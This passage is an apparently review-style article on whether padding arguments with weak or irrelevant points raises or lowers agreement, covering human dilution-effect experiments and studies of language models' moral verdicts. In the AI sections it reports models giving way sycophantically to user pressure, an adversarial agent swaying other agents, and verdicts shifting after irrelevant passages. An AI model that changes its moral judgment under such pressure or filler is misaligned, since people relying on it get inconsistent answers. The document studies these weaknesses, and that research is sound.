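# Padding moral arguments with weak or irrelevant points: does it raise or lower language models' agreement?

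## What padding is, and three predictions about its effect

Padding is material in an argument that gives little or no further reason to accept the conclusion, such as an irrelevant detail, a repeated reason, or a minor consideration added to a major one. Psychologists have often found that padding makes people judge an argument as weaker, which they call the dilution effect. Some experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have found the opposite, with padded arguments winning more agreement than the same arguments without padding. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) lists mental health counselling and content moderation among the settings where organisations already use such models. In either setting, a moral verdict that changes with irrelevant text would be a fault.

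### Three kinds of padding

A short moral argument can serve as the example.

> Anna has promised to meet a friend for lunch. On the way she finds a stranger bleeding heavily at the roadside, and no ambulance can come soon. She should break her promise and drive the stranger to hospital, because the stranger may die without treatment.

An irrelevant point, such as "The hospital opened in 1974", has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true. A redundant point, such as "If nobody gets the stranger to a doctor, the stranger could lose their life", restates a reason that the argument already contains. A weak point, such as "Anna could also collect a prescription from the hospital pharmacy", supports the conclusion, but much less than the main reason does. Psychologists call information diagnostic if it helps to decide the question and nondiagnostic if it does not. The opening date and the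 restatement are nondiagnostic, while the prescription is very slightly diagnostic.

It is hard to make a passage truly irrelevant to a moral case, because almost any fact about a person's circumstances can become an excuse. Shaw and colleagues built a set of "moral distractors", emotionally coloured passages that add no fact capable of changing the moral assessment. They took short personal narratives from a psychological database and removed the extreme ones, such as the death of a family member, because a bereavement could plausibly release someone from ordinary duties. They also started each dilemma with the word "Later" to separate it in time from the narrative. The remaining narratives were about mild things such as a picnic, a foul smell or getting ready for work. Unlike the hospital's opening date, most of these passages still carry a mood by design, so if a verdict changes after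 the foul smell, the cause may be the unpleasantness rather than the extra text.

Weakness is a matter of degree. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch wrote strong, moderate and weak arguments for an annual full-body health check. The strong argument was early detection of cardiovascular disease, the moderate one was advice on changing one's diet, and the weak one was a free video about lowering cholesterol. The line between moderate and weak matters because, under one of the rules below, a moderate point can help a case that a weak point would harm.

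Whether a point is redundant depends on its source as well as its wording. If a second bystander independently reports that the stranger is losing blood, that is new evidence even in the same words, but the first bystander repeating the report adds none.

### Bayes, adding and averaging

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how much padding should change a listener's belief. The listener starts with some odds that the conclusion is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, which is how much more probable that piece is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Suppose the listener starts at even odds, a probability of 0.50, and hears a reason with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Adding a weak point with a ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 4.8 to 1, or 0.83. An irrelevant point is equally probable whether or not the conclusion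 is true, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.80. Repeating the first reason should also leave the probability at 0.80, because the listener learns nothing new from it. A listener who mistakes the repetition for new evidence multiplies by 4 again and ends at 16 to 1, or 0.94.

These figures are stipulated. Nobody can measure how much more probable "the stranger may die" is if Anna ought to break her promise than if she ought not to, and moral reasons may not be evidence in this sense at all. So for moral arguments, the benchmark gives only the direction in which confidence should change, not the amount. A supporting point should not lower confidence, and an irrelevant or repeated one should not change it.

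The adding rule is a hypothesis about how people (or models) actually combine points. Each supporting point raises the judgment by some amount of its own:

R = s₀ + Σ aᵢ

Here R is the final judgment, s₀ is the opinion before the argument and aᵢ is what point *i* contributes. Suppose the listener starts at 50 on an agreement scale from 0 to 100, the main reason adds 15 and the weak point adds 2.5. Agreement rises to 65 and then to 67.5. Obermaier and Koch describe this as treating each argument as an independent entity. Bayes' rule is also an adding rule when the points are independent of one another, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The Bayesian model that Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013) tested in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* therefore also predicts additive effects.

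The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed a different rule, on which the judgment is a weighted mean of the points. Noventa, Massidda and Vidotto (2010), in *Initial conditions in the averaging cognitive model*, discuss its general form, which one can write as

R = (w₀s₀ + Σ wᵢsᵢ) / (w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

Each point now has a value sᵢ on the response scale and a weight wᵢ for its importance. The terms s₀ and w₀ are the value and weight of what the listener already believed. In Anderson's first version, from 1959, this was a person's opinion before hearing a communication. He later let it represent a field of prior beliefs. Noventa and colleagues point out that researchers have never agreed on a general way to handle it.

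With equal weights and an opening opinion of 50, a reason worth 80 raises agreement to (50 + 80)/2 = 65. Adding a point worth 55 then lowers it to (50 + 80 + 55)/3 = 61.7, even though the point favours the conclusion, since 55 is above neutral. Adding a second reason worth 80 instead would have raised agreement to 70.

A new point lowers agreement only if it is worth less than the listener's current judgment. The point worth 55 would raise agreement from 50 to 52.5 on its own, but would lower it if a stronger point had already brought it above 55. A moderate point worth 70 would raise agreement from 65 to 66.7. The size of the drop also depends on the weights. If the weak point gets a fifth of the weight of the others, agreement falls only from 65 to 64.1, which a small experiment would probably miss.

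The averaging model that Hotaling and colleagues tested takes the mean of the evidence alone, so two equally strong pieces produce the same judgment as one. Anderson's version also includes the opening opinion in the average, so a second strong reason can help by further outweighing that neutral starting point. Evidence that more strong reasons persuade better therefore does not refute averaging.

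### Telling dilution from length bias

The table sets the rules side by side. For an irrelevant point under averaging it assumes a neutral value of 50.

| Argument | Bayesian benchmark | Adding rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reason alone | 0.80 | 65 | 65 |
| Strong reason and weak point | 0.83 | 67.5 | 61.7 |
| Strong reason and irrelevant point | 0.80 | 65 | 65 with no weight on the point, 60 with equal weight |
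| Strong reason, stated twice | 0.80, or 0.94 on a double count | 65, or 80 on a double count | 65, or 70 on a double count |

To show dilution, an experimenter has to compare a strong reason alone with the same reason plus a weak point, and find that the padded version gets less agreement. The added point can also be irrelevant, since Hotaling and colleagues define the effect to cover both. Other comparisons are uninformative because, under every rule in the table, the padded argument will do better than no argument and worse than an argument with two strong reasons.

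Length bias is a tendency to find a text more convincing or better because it is longer, whatever its content. The clearest evidence of it would be higher agreement when a strong reason comes with an irrelevant point than when it stands alone. None of the three rules predicts that result, and the adding rule could produce it only if every extra sentence earned some credit just for being there. A rise after a weak point doesn't establish length bias, since Bayes' rule requires a small rise. A rise after a repeated reason is ambiguous, because the listener may have responded to the length or may have counted the reason twice. Irrelevant text of the same length can separate these two explanations.

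Many studies of length effects in language models lack this control. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a single adversarial agent argued among other agents, and on most tasks accuracy fell steadily as the adversary's rationale grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Length bias may explain this, but three paragraphs also have room for more reasons than one sentence, so a model that adds up reasons would also yield more to the longer text.

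Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, came closer to a clean test, using 240 short moral vignettes. They placed a verdict in the transcript as the model's own earlier answer, either bare or with a rationale, and then had a user voice the opposite opinion. Across nine models, the rationale made giving way 3.1 percentage points less likely. Much of this protection remained when they replaced the rationale with filler of the same length that claimed careful deliberation but contained no argument. The effect is small, and it concerns whether a model keeps a view under pressure, whereas the question about padding is whether a model adopts one. Some of the filler's effect also depended on the claim of careful deliberation, since filler without it protected less against one of the two challenges they tried.

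### When a weak point should lower belief

By the Bayesian benchmark, a model makes an error if its agreement falls after it reads a weak point that supports the conclusion. By definition, such a point has a likelihood ratio slightly above 1, and multiplying the odds by a number above 1 cannot reduce them. For example, Anna's errand at the pharmacy is a poor reason to drive to the hospital, but adding it should not make a model agree less.

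However, the calculation uses only the content of the point. A listener also learns that the advocate chose to make this point and not a better one. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested that inference with a game. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but a judge cannot. One contestant earns a reward if the judge concludes that the average length is above five inches, the other if the judge concludes that it is below, and each may reveal one stick. If the first contestant shows a six-inch stick, it is slightly longer than the midpoint, but a contestant who had an eight- or nine-inch stick would presumably have shown that instead.

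Of the 723 participants, about two thirds expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick. In this group, a weak stick pushed belief away from the contestant's side, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Participants without that expectation averaged 50.1. A general failure to combine evidence would not easily explain why the backfire appeared only among participants whose assumptions justified it.

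The same reasoning applies to padding, using the earlier numbers. If the speaker's decision to add a weak point, when they could have added a strong one or stopped, has a likelihood ratio of k, the odds after the padded argument are 4 × 1.2 × k. These fall below the original 4 if k is below 0.83. At k = 0.7, the listener's probability ends at 0.77 instead of 0.80. Mild suspicion about the speaker's choice can therefore make a weak point lower agreement without any mistake by the listener. Barnett and colleagues did not test this case, since their weak stick came first, with no strong evidence before it.

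Pulapura, Rohde and Lai studied surplus reasons more directly in *The lady doth protest too much!*. Their 60 participants read text-message exchanges in which someone reported an action and gave either no reasons for it or four. When the action was ordinary, participants took the four reasons as a sign that the speaker had expected disapproval. This suspicion seems to have cancelled the benefit of the reasons, since participants' estimates of how favourably the listener would feel did not credibly change. For unusual actions, which call for an explanation, the reasons did raise the estimates. The researchers' model had predicted that superfluous reasons would lower the estimates overall, but they did not find this effect. The experiment also does not strictly test dilution, because it compared four reasons with none.

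Whether the excuse applies to a language model depends on the prompt. If the padded argument comes from an advocate, the model could sensibly agree less because of what the advocate chose to include. If the experimenter inserts a stray passage before the dilemma without attributing it to anyone, the model has no advocate's choices to interpret. An experimenter can rule out the excuse by telling the model that the points were chosen at random.

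### What experimenters measure in models

"Agreement" can refer to different tasks. A model may agree with a conclusion, as when a user asks whether Anna should break her promise and the model answers yes. It may choose between two advocates, one arguing for the hospital and the other for keeping the lunch. Or it may grade a text, such as by marking a student's essay on Anna's case out of ten.

The Bayesian benchmark applies most directly to a model's agreement with a conclusion. It applies less directly to a choice between advocates, because padding on one side may tip a close contest while barely changing the model's confidence. It applies least directly to grading, because a marker can reject an essay's conclusion and still give it a high mark. A longer essay may also deserve a higher mark for covering more ground, or a lower one for wasting the reader's time. A higher grade for a padded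 text is therefore weak evidence that the padding would persuade the model of the conclusion.

Researchers measure a model's agreement in three main ways. They can ask it for a rating, say from 0 to 100. They can compare its answers with and without the argument and count the changes; the persuasion rate is the share of trials in which the model adopts the position a message argues for. They can also look at the probability the model assigns to each possible answer token, such as "A" or "B", where a token is the unit of text a model produces at each step.

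Token probabilities are the most sensitive of these. If the probability of "yes" shifts from 0.80 to 0.83, a count of changed answers would usually miss it because the answer is still "yes". Shaw and colleagues used this method on dilemmas with two possible actions, where usually one follows a common moral rule and the other breaks it. They divided the probability of the rule-following action by the total probability of both actions. Models can favour an option because of its position, so the researchers ran every dilemma with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

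Counting changed answers needs more care, because a model may give a different answer the second time even if nobody challenges the first. Huang and Zhang therefore compared each replay with a matched control that removed only the user's challenge. Even then, the result depended heavily on which cases they chose. A mildly worded opposing opinion moved verdicts by about 40 percentage points more on vignettes where a model's own repeated answers were split than on vignettes where all 21 of its answers had agreed. A test of padding could therefore show little effect on clear-cut dilemmas like Anna's and a large one on close calls. Huang and Zhang also asked the question both ways and found that models under pressure drifted toward the word "no", which means "acceptable" if the question is whether the act was wrong and "wrong" if the question is whether it was acceptable.

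## Dilution in human judgment and persuasion

The classic experiments on dilution tested predictions rather than arguments. In 1981 the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict how strong an electric shock a student could stand. Fein and Hilton (1992) summarise the result in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*. People who knew only the student's subject expected an engineering student to withstand stronger shocks than a music student. When they also learned an irrelevant fact, such as that the student was Catholic, the gap between the two predictions shrank.

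Another task, which Zukier extended in 1982, was to predict a student's grades. People who heard that he studied 31 hours a week predicted a high grade point average (GPA), and people who heard 3 hours predicted a low one. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability* that details such as the number of plants he kept pulled both predictions toward the middle. Dilution therefore makes a prediction less extreme in either direction. An argument favours one side, so diluting it means less agreement with that side.

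Nisbett and Zukier explained the effect by similarity. To predict whether a student will get poor grades, people compare him with their picture of a student who does. Features that match the picture raise the similarity, and features that are not part of it lower it. A student who studies three hours a week fits the picture well. If he also plays tennis and keeps plants, he fits it less well, and the prediction weakens even though neither detail is evidence against it. It is less clear what people would compare an argument with. Perhaps they have a picture of a convincing case, and a stray remark makes an argument fit it less well, but Nisbett and Zukier did not test this.

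### Beads and faces

In 1975 the psychologist James Shanteau ran an experiment that Hotaling and colleagues call one of the clearest demonstrations of dilution. It used a task with a correct answer. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and Box B held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each back before drawing the next, and participants estimated the probability that the box was A. The beads drawn were, in order, white, white, white, red, white, red.

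A white bead is 7/3 times as probable from Box A as from Box B, and a red bead is 3/7 times as probable. If the two boxes are equally likely at the start, two white beads make the odds 49 to 9 in favor of Box A, a probability of 84.5%. Each additional pair of one white and one red bead multiplies the odds by 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, so the correct answer is still 84.5% after four beads and after six.

| Beads so far | Correct probability of Box A | Mean judgment | Share of white beads |
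|---|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84.5% | 69.3% | 100% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84.5% | 64.0% | 75% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84.5% | 60.6% | 67% |

Participants' judgments were too cautious from the start and moved further from the right answer as uninformative pairs arrived. They fell along with the share of white beads, as an averaging rule would predict. Similarity, at least on a simple reading, explains this less well, because four white beads out of six look more like a box with 70% white beads than two out of two do.

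The beads are not quite padding, however, because each added pair contained one bead for Box A and one against it. Such a pair is more like a reason and an equally strong counter-reason than a remark about when the hospital opened. Someone who gives slightly too much weight to the red bead would also show the drop.

Hotaling and colleagues tested something closer to a strong reason paired with a weak one. They blended photographs of two men, the heads of two imaginary families, and asked 19 students which family each blended face belonged to, with a $20 bonus for the best scorer. The top half of a face might strongly resemble one man while the bottom half resembled him only slightly. Students chose the correct family less often when they saw both halves of such a face than when they saw only the stronger half, even though both halves pointed to that family. Accuracy fell most when the halves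 differed most in strength, and it fell further when the researchers slid the halves apart. But students answered correctly more often with two weak halves than with one, which simple averaging of the evidence cannot explain.

### Expecting to explain oneself

Tetlock and Boettger asked whether expecting to justify a judgment would reduce the dilution caused by irrelevant facts. They had 160 undergraduates predict the GPA of a student, Robert, and the likelihood that a psychotherapy patient, David, was a child abuser. The diagnostic facts were Robert's hours of study and, for David, either violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem or a wish to adopt a second child and volunteer work at a school. Some participants also read irrelevant facts, for example that Robert was cheerful or that David had hurt his back skiing.

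The researchers took unusual care to ensure that the facts were irrelevant. They used a fact only if at least 80% of a separate group of students rated it as having no value for the prediction. They also checked that the facts were still uninformative when combined and did not suggest an average person. If facts such as Robert sometimes playing tennis had suggested an average person, it could have been sensible to move the prediction toward the average.

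Half the participants believed their answers were confidential, and the other half expected to discuss their impressions in a taped interview. The table shows how extreme the predictions were, measured by their average distance from the neutral answer, which was a GPA of 3.0 for Robert and the midpoint of an 11-point scale for David.

| Facts given | Robert, confidential | Robert, interview | David, confidential | David, interview |
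|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With contrary facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With further supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts made confidential predictions 45% less extreme for Robert and 38% less extreme for David. Among participants who expected an interview, they made predictions 82% less extreme in both cases. When predicting Robert's grades, these participants reacted to his cheerfulness and tennis playing almost as strongly as others reacted to real evidence against the prediction. Mere caution does not explain this, because expecting an interview did not make predictions more moderate when participants had only diagnostic facts, and it made predictions more extreme when they had further supporting facts.

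In their written thoughts, one participant took Robert never having dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another read his cheerfulness as superficiality. People who expected to explain themselves worked harder on all the material, including the worthless part, so asking for careful reasons is not an obvious cure for dilution.

These comparisons rest on about 20 people per group, and the grade result did not replicate in a much larger study. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment that gave 796 participants either diagnostic facts alone or the same facts with irrelevant ones, including the student's cheerfulness. It found no dilution. The drop in Tetlock and Boettger's confidential group was about 1.1 standard deviations,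 and a sample of 796, split evenly, would probably be large enough to detect an effect a fifth of that size. So either the original effect was much smaller than it looked, or it depends on something that differed between the experiments.

### Do people assume that every detail matters?

Tetlock and Boettger themselves suggested that participants might be behaving reasonably. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in ordinary conversation expect one another to say relevant things. Dilution may therefore occur because participants who read that Robert plays tennis trust that the experimenter had some reason to mention it.

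In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), Igou and Bless asked participants to judge a product. Irrelevant information reduced the influence of favourable or unfavourable information on participants' opinions. This reduction disappeared when the researchers warned them that some of what they were about to read might not be relevant.

The warning removes the assumption that the information is relevant, but it also prompts people to look for useless facts and discard them, which could reduce dilution whatever its cause. Tetlock and Boettger found dilution even though they had told participants that they might not find the information useful and could simply give the average answer.

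Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to keep the experimenter from seeming to be the source of the evidence. Participants read about a death in Paris and estimated how likely it was that the defendant, Siem, had assaulted the victim. They then read that Siem had repeatedly threatened the victim in a dispute about drugs. Some also read that he took long strides and liked bright clothes. These statements came from witnesses in one version and had no named source in the other.

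The threats alone raised the estimate of guilt by 7.4 points out of 100 when they came from a witness and by 9.3 points when they had no named source. With the strides and the clothes added, the estimate fell by 1.4 points in the witness version and rose by only 4.8 in the version with no named source. Madsen and colleagues concluded that dilution does not depend on conversation with the experimenter. They also cited the psychologist Markus Kemmelmeier, who pointed out that dilution occurs in accounting audits, where the person supplying the information may be trying to deceive.

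That conclusion seems too strong. The experimenters still wrote the case summary, and people assume that courts hear testimony for a reason. In the witness version, the irrelevant statements also came from an unreliable witness, whose presence could make the prosecution's case look weak.

A second experiment, with 100 participants, varied the witnesses' reliability. Each participant estimated how a jury would react with and without the irrelevant testimony. When a reliable witness reported the threats, the estimate of guilt was 71.6, and an unreliable witness's remarks about clothes reduced it to 63.8. When the witnesses swapped roles, the irrelevant testimony made no significant difference. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant remarks from reliable people dilute less. However, in the swapped version the unreliable witness's report of the threats had already lowered the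 estimate from 64.2 to 56.1, so there was no increase for the irrelevant testimony to dilute.

### Which irrelevant details dilute?

Some useless facts dilute people's judgments more than others, according to three studies from 1989 that Fein and Hilton describe. Facts that people rarely find useful for judging anyone, such as that a person bought a notebook before class, had very little effect. Facts that are useful for many judgments but not the one at hand, such as how a person gets on with his parents, did dilute judgments. Hilton and Fein called these facts pseudorelevant. If people simply averaged in a zero for every useless fact, both kinds would dilute equally. In Fein and Hilton's 1992 experiment, pseudorelevant details about a political candidate also weakened the link between people's opinion of the candidate's party and their willingness to vote for the candidate.

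Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, tested the similarity explanation more directly by varying how typical the added details were of the category that supported the prediction. Details that fitted the category badly produced dilution, as in the original experiments, but details that fitted better left the prediction unchanged or strengthened it. For example, suppose we are told that the student who studies three hours a week also sleeps until noon. This invented detail may make him seem more like the idle type, even if late sleepers get the same grades as everyone else.

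This result means that we can't predict whether a point will weaken or strengthen an argument just from knowing that it's irrelevant. A useless detail that suits the story may strengthen it. In Anna's case, the colour of the stranger's blood would add nothing to the reason for going to hospital, but it would probably suit the emergency better than the hospital's opening date. An experimenter who tries only one or two irrelevant points could easily find either dilution or its reverse.

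### Which judgment is the mistaken one?

All of these accounts assume that people judge accurately without padding and that padding introduces the error. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes an experiment that tested this assumption. Participants looked at simple images whose evidential value the researchers could calculate, and estimated the likelihood ratio directly. They gave lower ratios when uninformative evidence accompanied informative evidence, which is the usual dilution effect. But the lower ratios were the accurate ones, and participants overestimated the informative evidence when they saw it alone.

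Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the same pattern across five experiments. They propose that people who see only one piece of evidence make a biased guess about the missing piece. Suppose a reason has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the listener starts at even odds but assumes that the missing piece would also help, with a ratio of 1.5. The odds become 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. When the second piece proves worthless, the listener drops the assumption, and the probability falls to the correct value, 0.80.

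This account fits arguments quite well, but not the bead task, where people underestimated the evidence from the first two beads and then became less accurate. Someone who hears one good reason may expect the speaker to have others, and a weak second reason disappoints that expectation. Nobody can calculate the right level of confidence in a moral argument, so a drop in agreement after padding does not by itself show whether the padded or the unpadded judgment was wrong.

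### From evidence to arguments

Obermaier and Koch extended the question to persuasion in four experiments with German-language messages. Participants read one post or article arguing for a proposal and rated the proposal on five pairs of words, such as "bad" and "good", each on a five-point scale. The topics were the renovation of a cultural centre, the rebuilding of a railway line, the renovation of a swimming pool and an annual health check for young adults. After exclusions, the four experiments had 153, 172, 118 and 123 participants.

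The strong reason for the cultural centre was better insulation and heating, which would save energy and reduce air pollution. The additions were an extra window, softer lighting in the foyer and new terrace tiles. For the railway, the strong reason was that the journey would be 30 minutes shorter, and the additions were a straighter, quieter and smoother ride. In these two experiments, the participants themselves rated how strong the arguments were afterwards. For the pool and the health check, Obermaier and Koch tested candidate arguments on 30 and 55 students beforehand and chose from those rated strongest and weakest.

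| Proposal | Strength of the added points (1 to 5) | Attitude after strong reason alone | Attitude after strong reason and added points | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.13 to 3.33 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.45 |
| Railway line | 2.49 to 3.20 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.33 |
| Swimming pool | 2.13 to 2.43 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.39 |
| Health check, weak additions | 1.45 to 1.82 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |
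| Health check, moderate additions | 3.16 to 3.47 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.54 |

Obermaier and Koch reported the effect size for the pool, and the others are calculated from their means and standard deviations. There were four added points for the pool and three for the others.

The first result surprised them, because the window, lights and tiles helped even though they had meant these points to be weak. When the railway experiment gave the opposite result, they proposed that participants had found the cultural centre's added points too close in strength to its main reason. They tested this after-the-fact explanation in the health check experiment, where adding three moderate points raised support for the check and adding three weak ones lowered it.

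Obermaier and Koch attribute the difference to how weak the added points are, which could mean weak relative to the strong arguments or weak in absolute terms. By their own figures, the gap between strong and moderate arguments for the health check (1.22 standard deviations) was almost the same as the gap between strong and weak arguments for the railway (1.23), yet the moderate points raised support and the weak ones reduced it. The average rating of the added points on the strength scale, where 3 is the midpoint, separates the cases better. Support rose when the additions averaged above 3 and fell when they averaged below 3. This pattern rests on only five comparisons and still needs to be tested.

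The drops are modest, between a quarter and a half of a point on a five-point scale. Obermaier and Koch used one-tailed tests, which more readily count a difference as significant if it lies in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test of the railway drop, calculated from the means they report, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drops for the pool and the health check would still be significant, but only narrowly.

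No group read a message without arguments either, so we cannot tell whether the weak points had any persuasive value. In the railway experiment, people who read only the three weak points ended at 2.70, below the neutral 3. Points like these may count against a proposal by themselves. In 2011 Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found a similar effect in predictions about politics and public policy. In one question, reproduced by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), they asked how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives, given that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* quotes their finding on policy that people who read weak positive evidence thought success less likely than people who read no evidence, though others had judged the same evidence to be supportive. If the weak points about the railway had the same effect,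 averaging would not be needed to explain the drop.

In *“Top 10” reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia studied lists of ten reasons that experts at government agencies and a non-profit organisation had drawn up to persuade people to stop smoking, vote or exercise. In four studies, including the mildly strong reasons made the message less persuasive, although the experts had evidently expected the opposite. Weaver and colleagues connect this to earlier work in which people add up the strength of the points when they present a case but average it when they judge one.

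The averaging rule could reconcile their result with the health check, where moderate points helped, because under that rule a point's effect depends on the reader's current judgment. Most people already think that smoking is bad for them, so a mild reason to stop may be weaker than their current judgment and pull that judgment down. Obermaier and Koch deliberately chose unfamiliar proposals, and a moderate reason is more likely to persuade readers who have no firm opinion. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying what readers believed beforehand.

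*When Less is More*, a preprint on legal reasoning and the regulation of AI, also compares a strong argument alone with a strong argument and a weak one, with mixed results. In its first study the weak argument seemed to reduce persuasion, but the second study did not replicate this. In the third, a weak argument lowered the overall persuasiveness if it opposed the reader's initial position. This may be because people tend to look for faults in arguments against their own view, and a weak argument gives them one.

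### Involved and uninvolved readers

Some readers instead agree more when a message contains extra arguments. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo compared messages containing three arguments with messages containing nine. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, report that readers who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more with the nine-argument messages. A reader who assumes that a long message is probably a good one can agree with it without examining any of the arguments.

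Readers with a personal stake in the question respond more to the quality of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed students magazine advertisements with strong or weak arguments for a product, endorsed by sports stars or ordinary people. Argument strength mattered more to students whom the researchers had involved in the choice of product, and the endorser mattered more to the others. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, summarize Petty and Cacioppo's broader research as finding that argument quality affects the attitudes of highly involved people but not those of the less involved.

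The preference for nine arguments is the nearest human counterpart to length bias, but it doesn't prove that people favor length itself, since nine arguments also contain more reasons than three. Petty and Cacioppo's result is also hard to reconcile with Obermaier and Koch's. Obermaier and Koch deliberately chose topics in which their participants had little at stake. If such readers count arguments, four or five should have persuaded them better than one, whatever the quality, but adding weak arguments reduced support. Obermaier and Koch suggest that uninvolved readers may see weak points as especially weak and that involved readers may find more in them, which is nearly the reverse of Petty and Cacioppo's account. They did not vary involvement, so they could not test this. Their messages were also short enough that readers could hardly miss a weak argument, such as a break from routine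 as one of four reasons for a medical examination.

More recent work suggests that a high number of arguments can pull the same reader in both directions. When a researcher writing for the Rotman School of Management asked 249 people whether few or many arguments would persuade better, 59% chose many. The researcher and two colleagues proposed that the effects of adding arguments may cancel out. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) names two candidates, since adding arguments makes a communicator seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. Seeming intent on persuading could make readers suspicious of the communicator's motives, and that suspicion makes a weak point count against its own side. If so, padding might raise agreement among trusting readers and lower it among wary ones, with no visible effect on average.

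### Moral judgments

Only one of these lines of research has examined moral judgment directly. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which 2,535 participants judged the character of people who had behaved well or badly. Irrelevant information made the judgments less extreme in both directions, and the effect was more robust for bad people than for good ones. The researchers found that it was not caused by extra details making wrongdoers seem more human and so more sympathetic. The sample is far larger than those in the early experiments, so dilution is hard to dismiss as an accident of small samples, despite the failed replication with grades.

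Judging someone's character is different from responding to a moral argument. The participants read about a person and decided how good or bad that person was. They were not asked whether they accepted a moral conclusion after reading a padded argument for it. The other studies are even further from testing moral arguments. Whether David abused a child or Siem assaulted his victim is a question of fact, however grave the act. Appeals to vote touch on civic duty, but they were lists of reasons for doing something. Arguments about AI regulation may involve moral claims, but they gave no consistent result.

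Obermaier and Koch's arguments also differ from many moral arguments in that they all appeal to good consequences, and the weak ones are weak because few people care much about the benefit. A moral argument may instead rest on a promise or a right, and a weak point added to it can then be a different kind of reason from the main one. If someone defends Anna's drive to the hospital by saying that a life is at stake and that she could collect a prescription, a listener may find the second point slightly indecent as well as minor. This could produce a larger drop than a window or a terrace tile does, though no human experiment covered here has measured it.

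Evidence on arguments in general suggests that people agree slightly less when the added points are clearly weak, and more when the points are moderately good and the reader has no firm opinion. Several experiments have found the drop in agreement, but it has also failed to replicate, and its size for moral arguments is unknown.

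## Irrelevant details and extra appeals in moral cases put to models

No published experiment appears to have added weak reasons to a moral argument step by step and measured whether a language model agreed more or less with the conclusion. The closest studies keep the reasons the same. Some put an irrelevant passage before a dilemma, and others change what a person in a quarrel says in their own defence. In Anna's case, padding the argument would mean adding the pharmacy to the reasons for driving to hospital, whereas these studies would open with a story about her morning or have her insist that she did nothing wrong.

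### A story before the dilemma

Shaw and colleagues assembled 30 texts and 30 images as distractors, with ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative items in each set. The texts average 941 characters and are all written in the second person, so the person they describe is also the one who later faces the dilemma. One neutral text describes brushing out a stiff hairdo after a party.

The researchers added the texts to three collections of moral cases. MoralChoice consists of short scenarios with two possible actions. The right choice is clear in 687 of them (for example, whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run) and ambiguous in 680 (for example, whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide). The researchers also used 500 questions from Norm Bank about whether an everyday action is wrong, and 250 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel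 and ask whether they behaved badly.

Three of the four models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, are small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. The fourth is OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. The table shows the average probability, across the clear-cut MoralChoice scenarios, that each model gave to the action that follows a common moral rule.

| Model | No passage | Neutral passage | Positive passage | Negative passage |
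|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline shift of over 30% refers to Llama, whose figure fell from 96.2% to 66.5%, a relative drop of 31%. Negative passages lowered the figure significantly in all four models, but by only about one point in GPT-4.1.

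Only the neutral passages resemble plain padding. They account for 20.5 of the 29.7 points that Llama lost, and positive passages lowered its figure as much as neutral ones did. So most of Llama's drop came from the presence of extra text, and the negative tone added about nine points. In the other three models, neutral text changed the figure by less than one point, so the drop after a negative passage was almost entirely due to its tone.

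Llama's fall looks like dilution, but it may also be confusion. Each score averages both orders of the options, so a model that ignored the question and always answered "A" would score exactly 50%. If Llama answered by letter alone half the time after a neutral passage, and otherwise as before, it would score 73% on the clear-cut scenarios and 53% on the ambiguous ones, where it had started at 56.1%. Its actual scores were 75.7% and 52.3%. The averages cannot confirm this explanation, because a small model that lost track of the question would score much the same as one that gave weight to the irrelevant details.

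### Neutral text has no consistent direction

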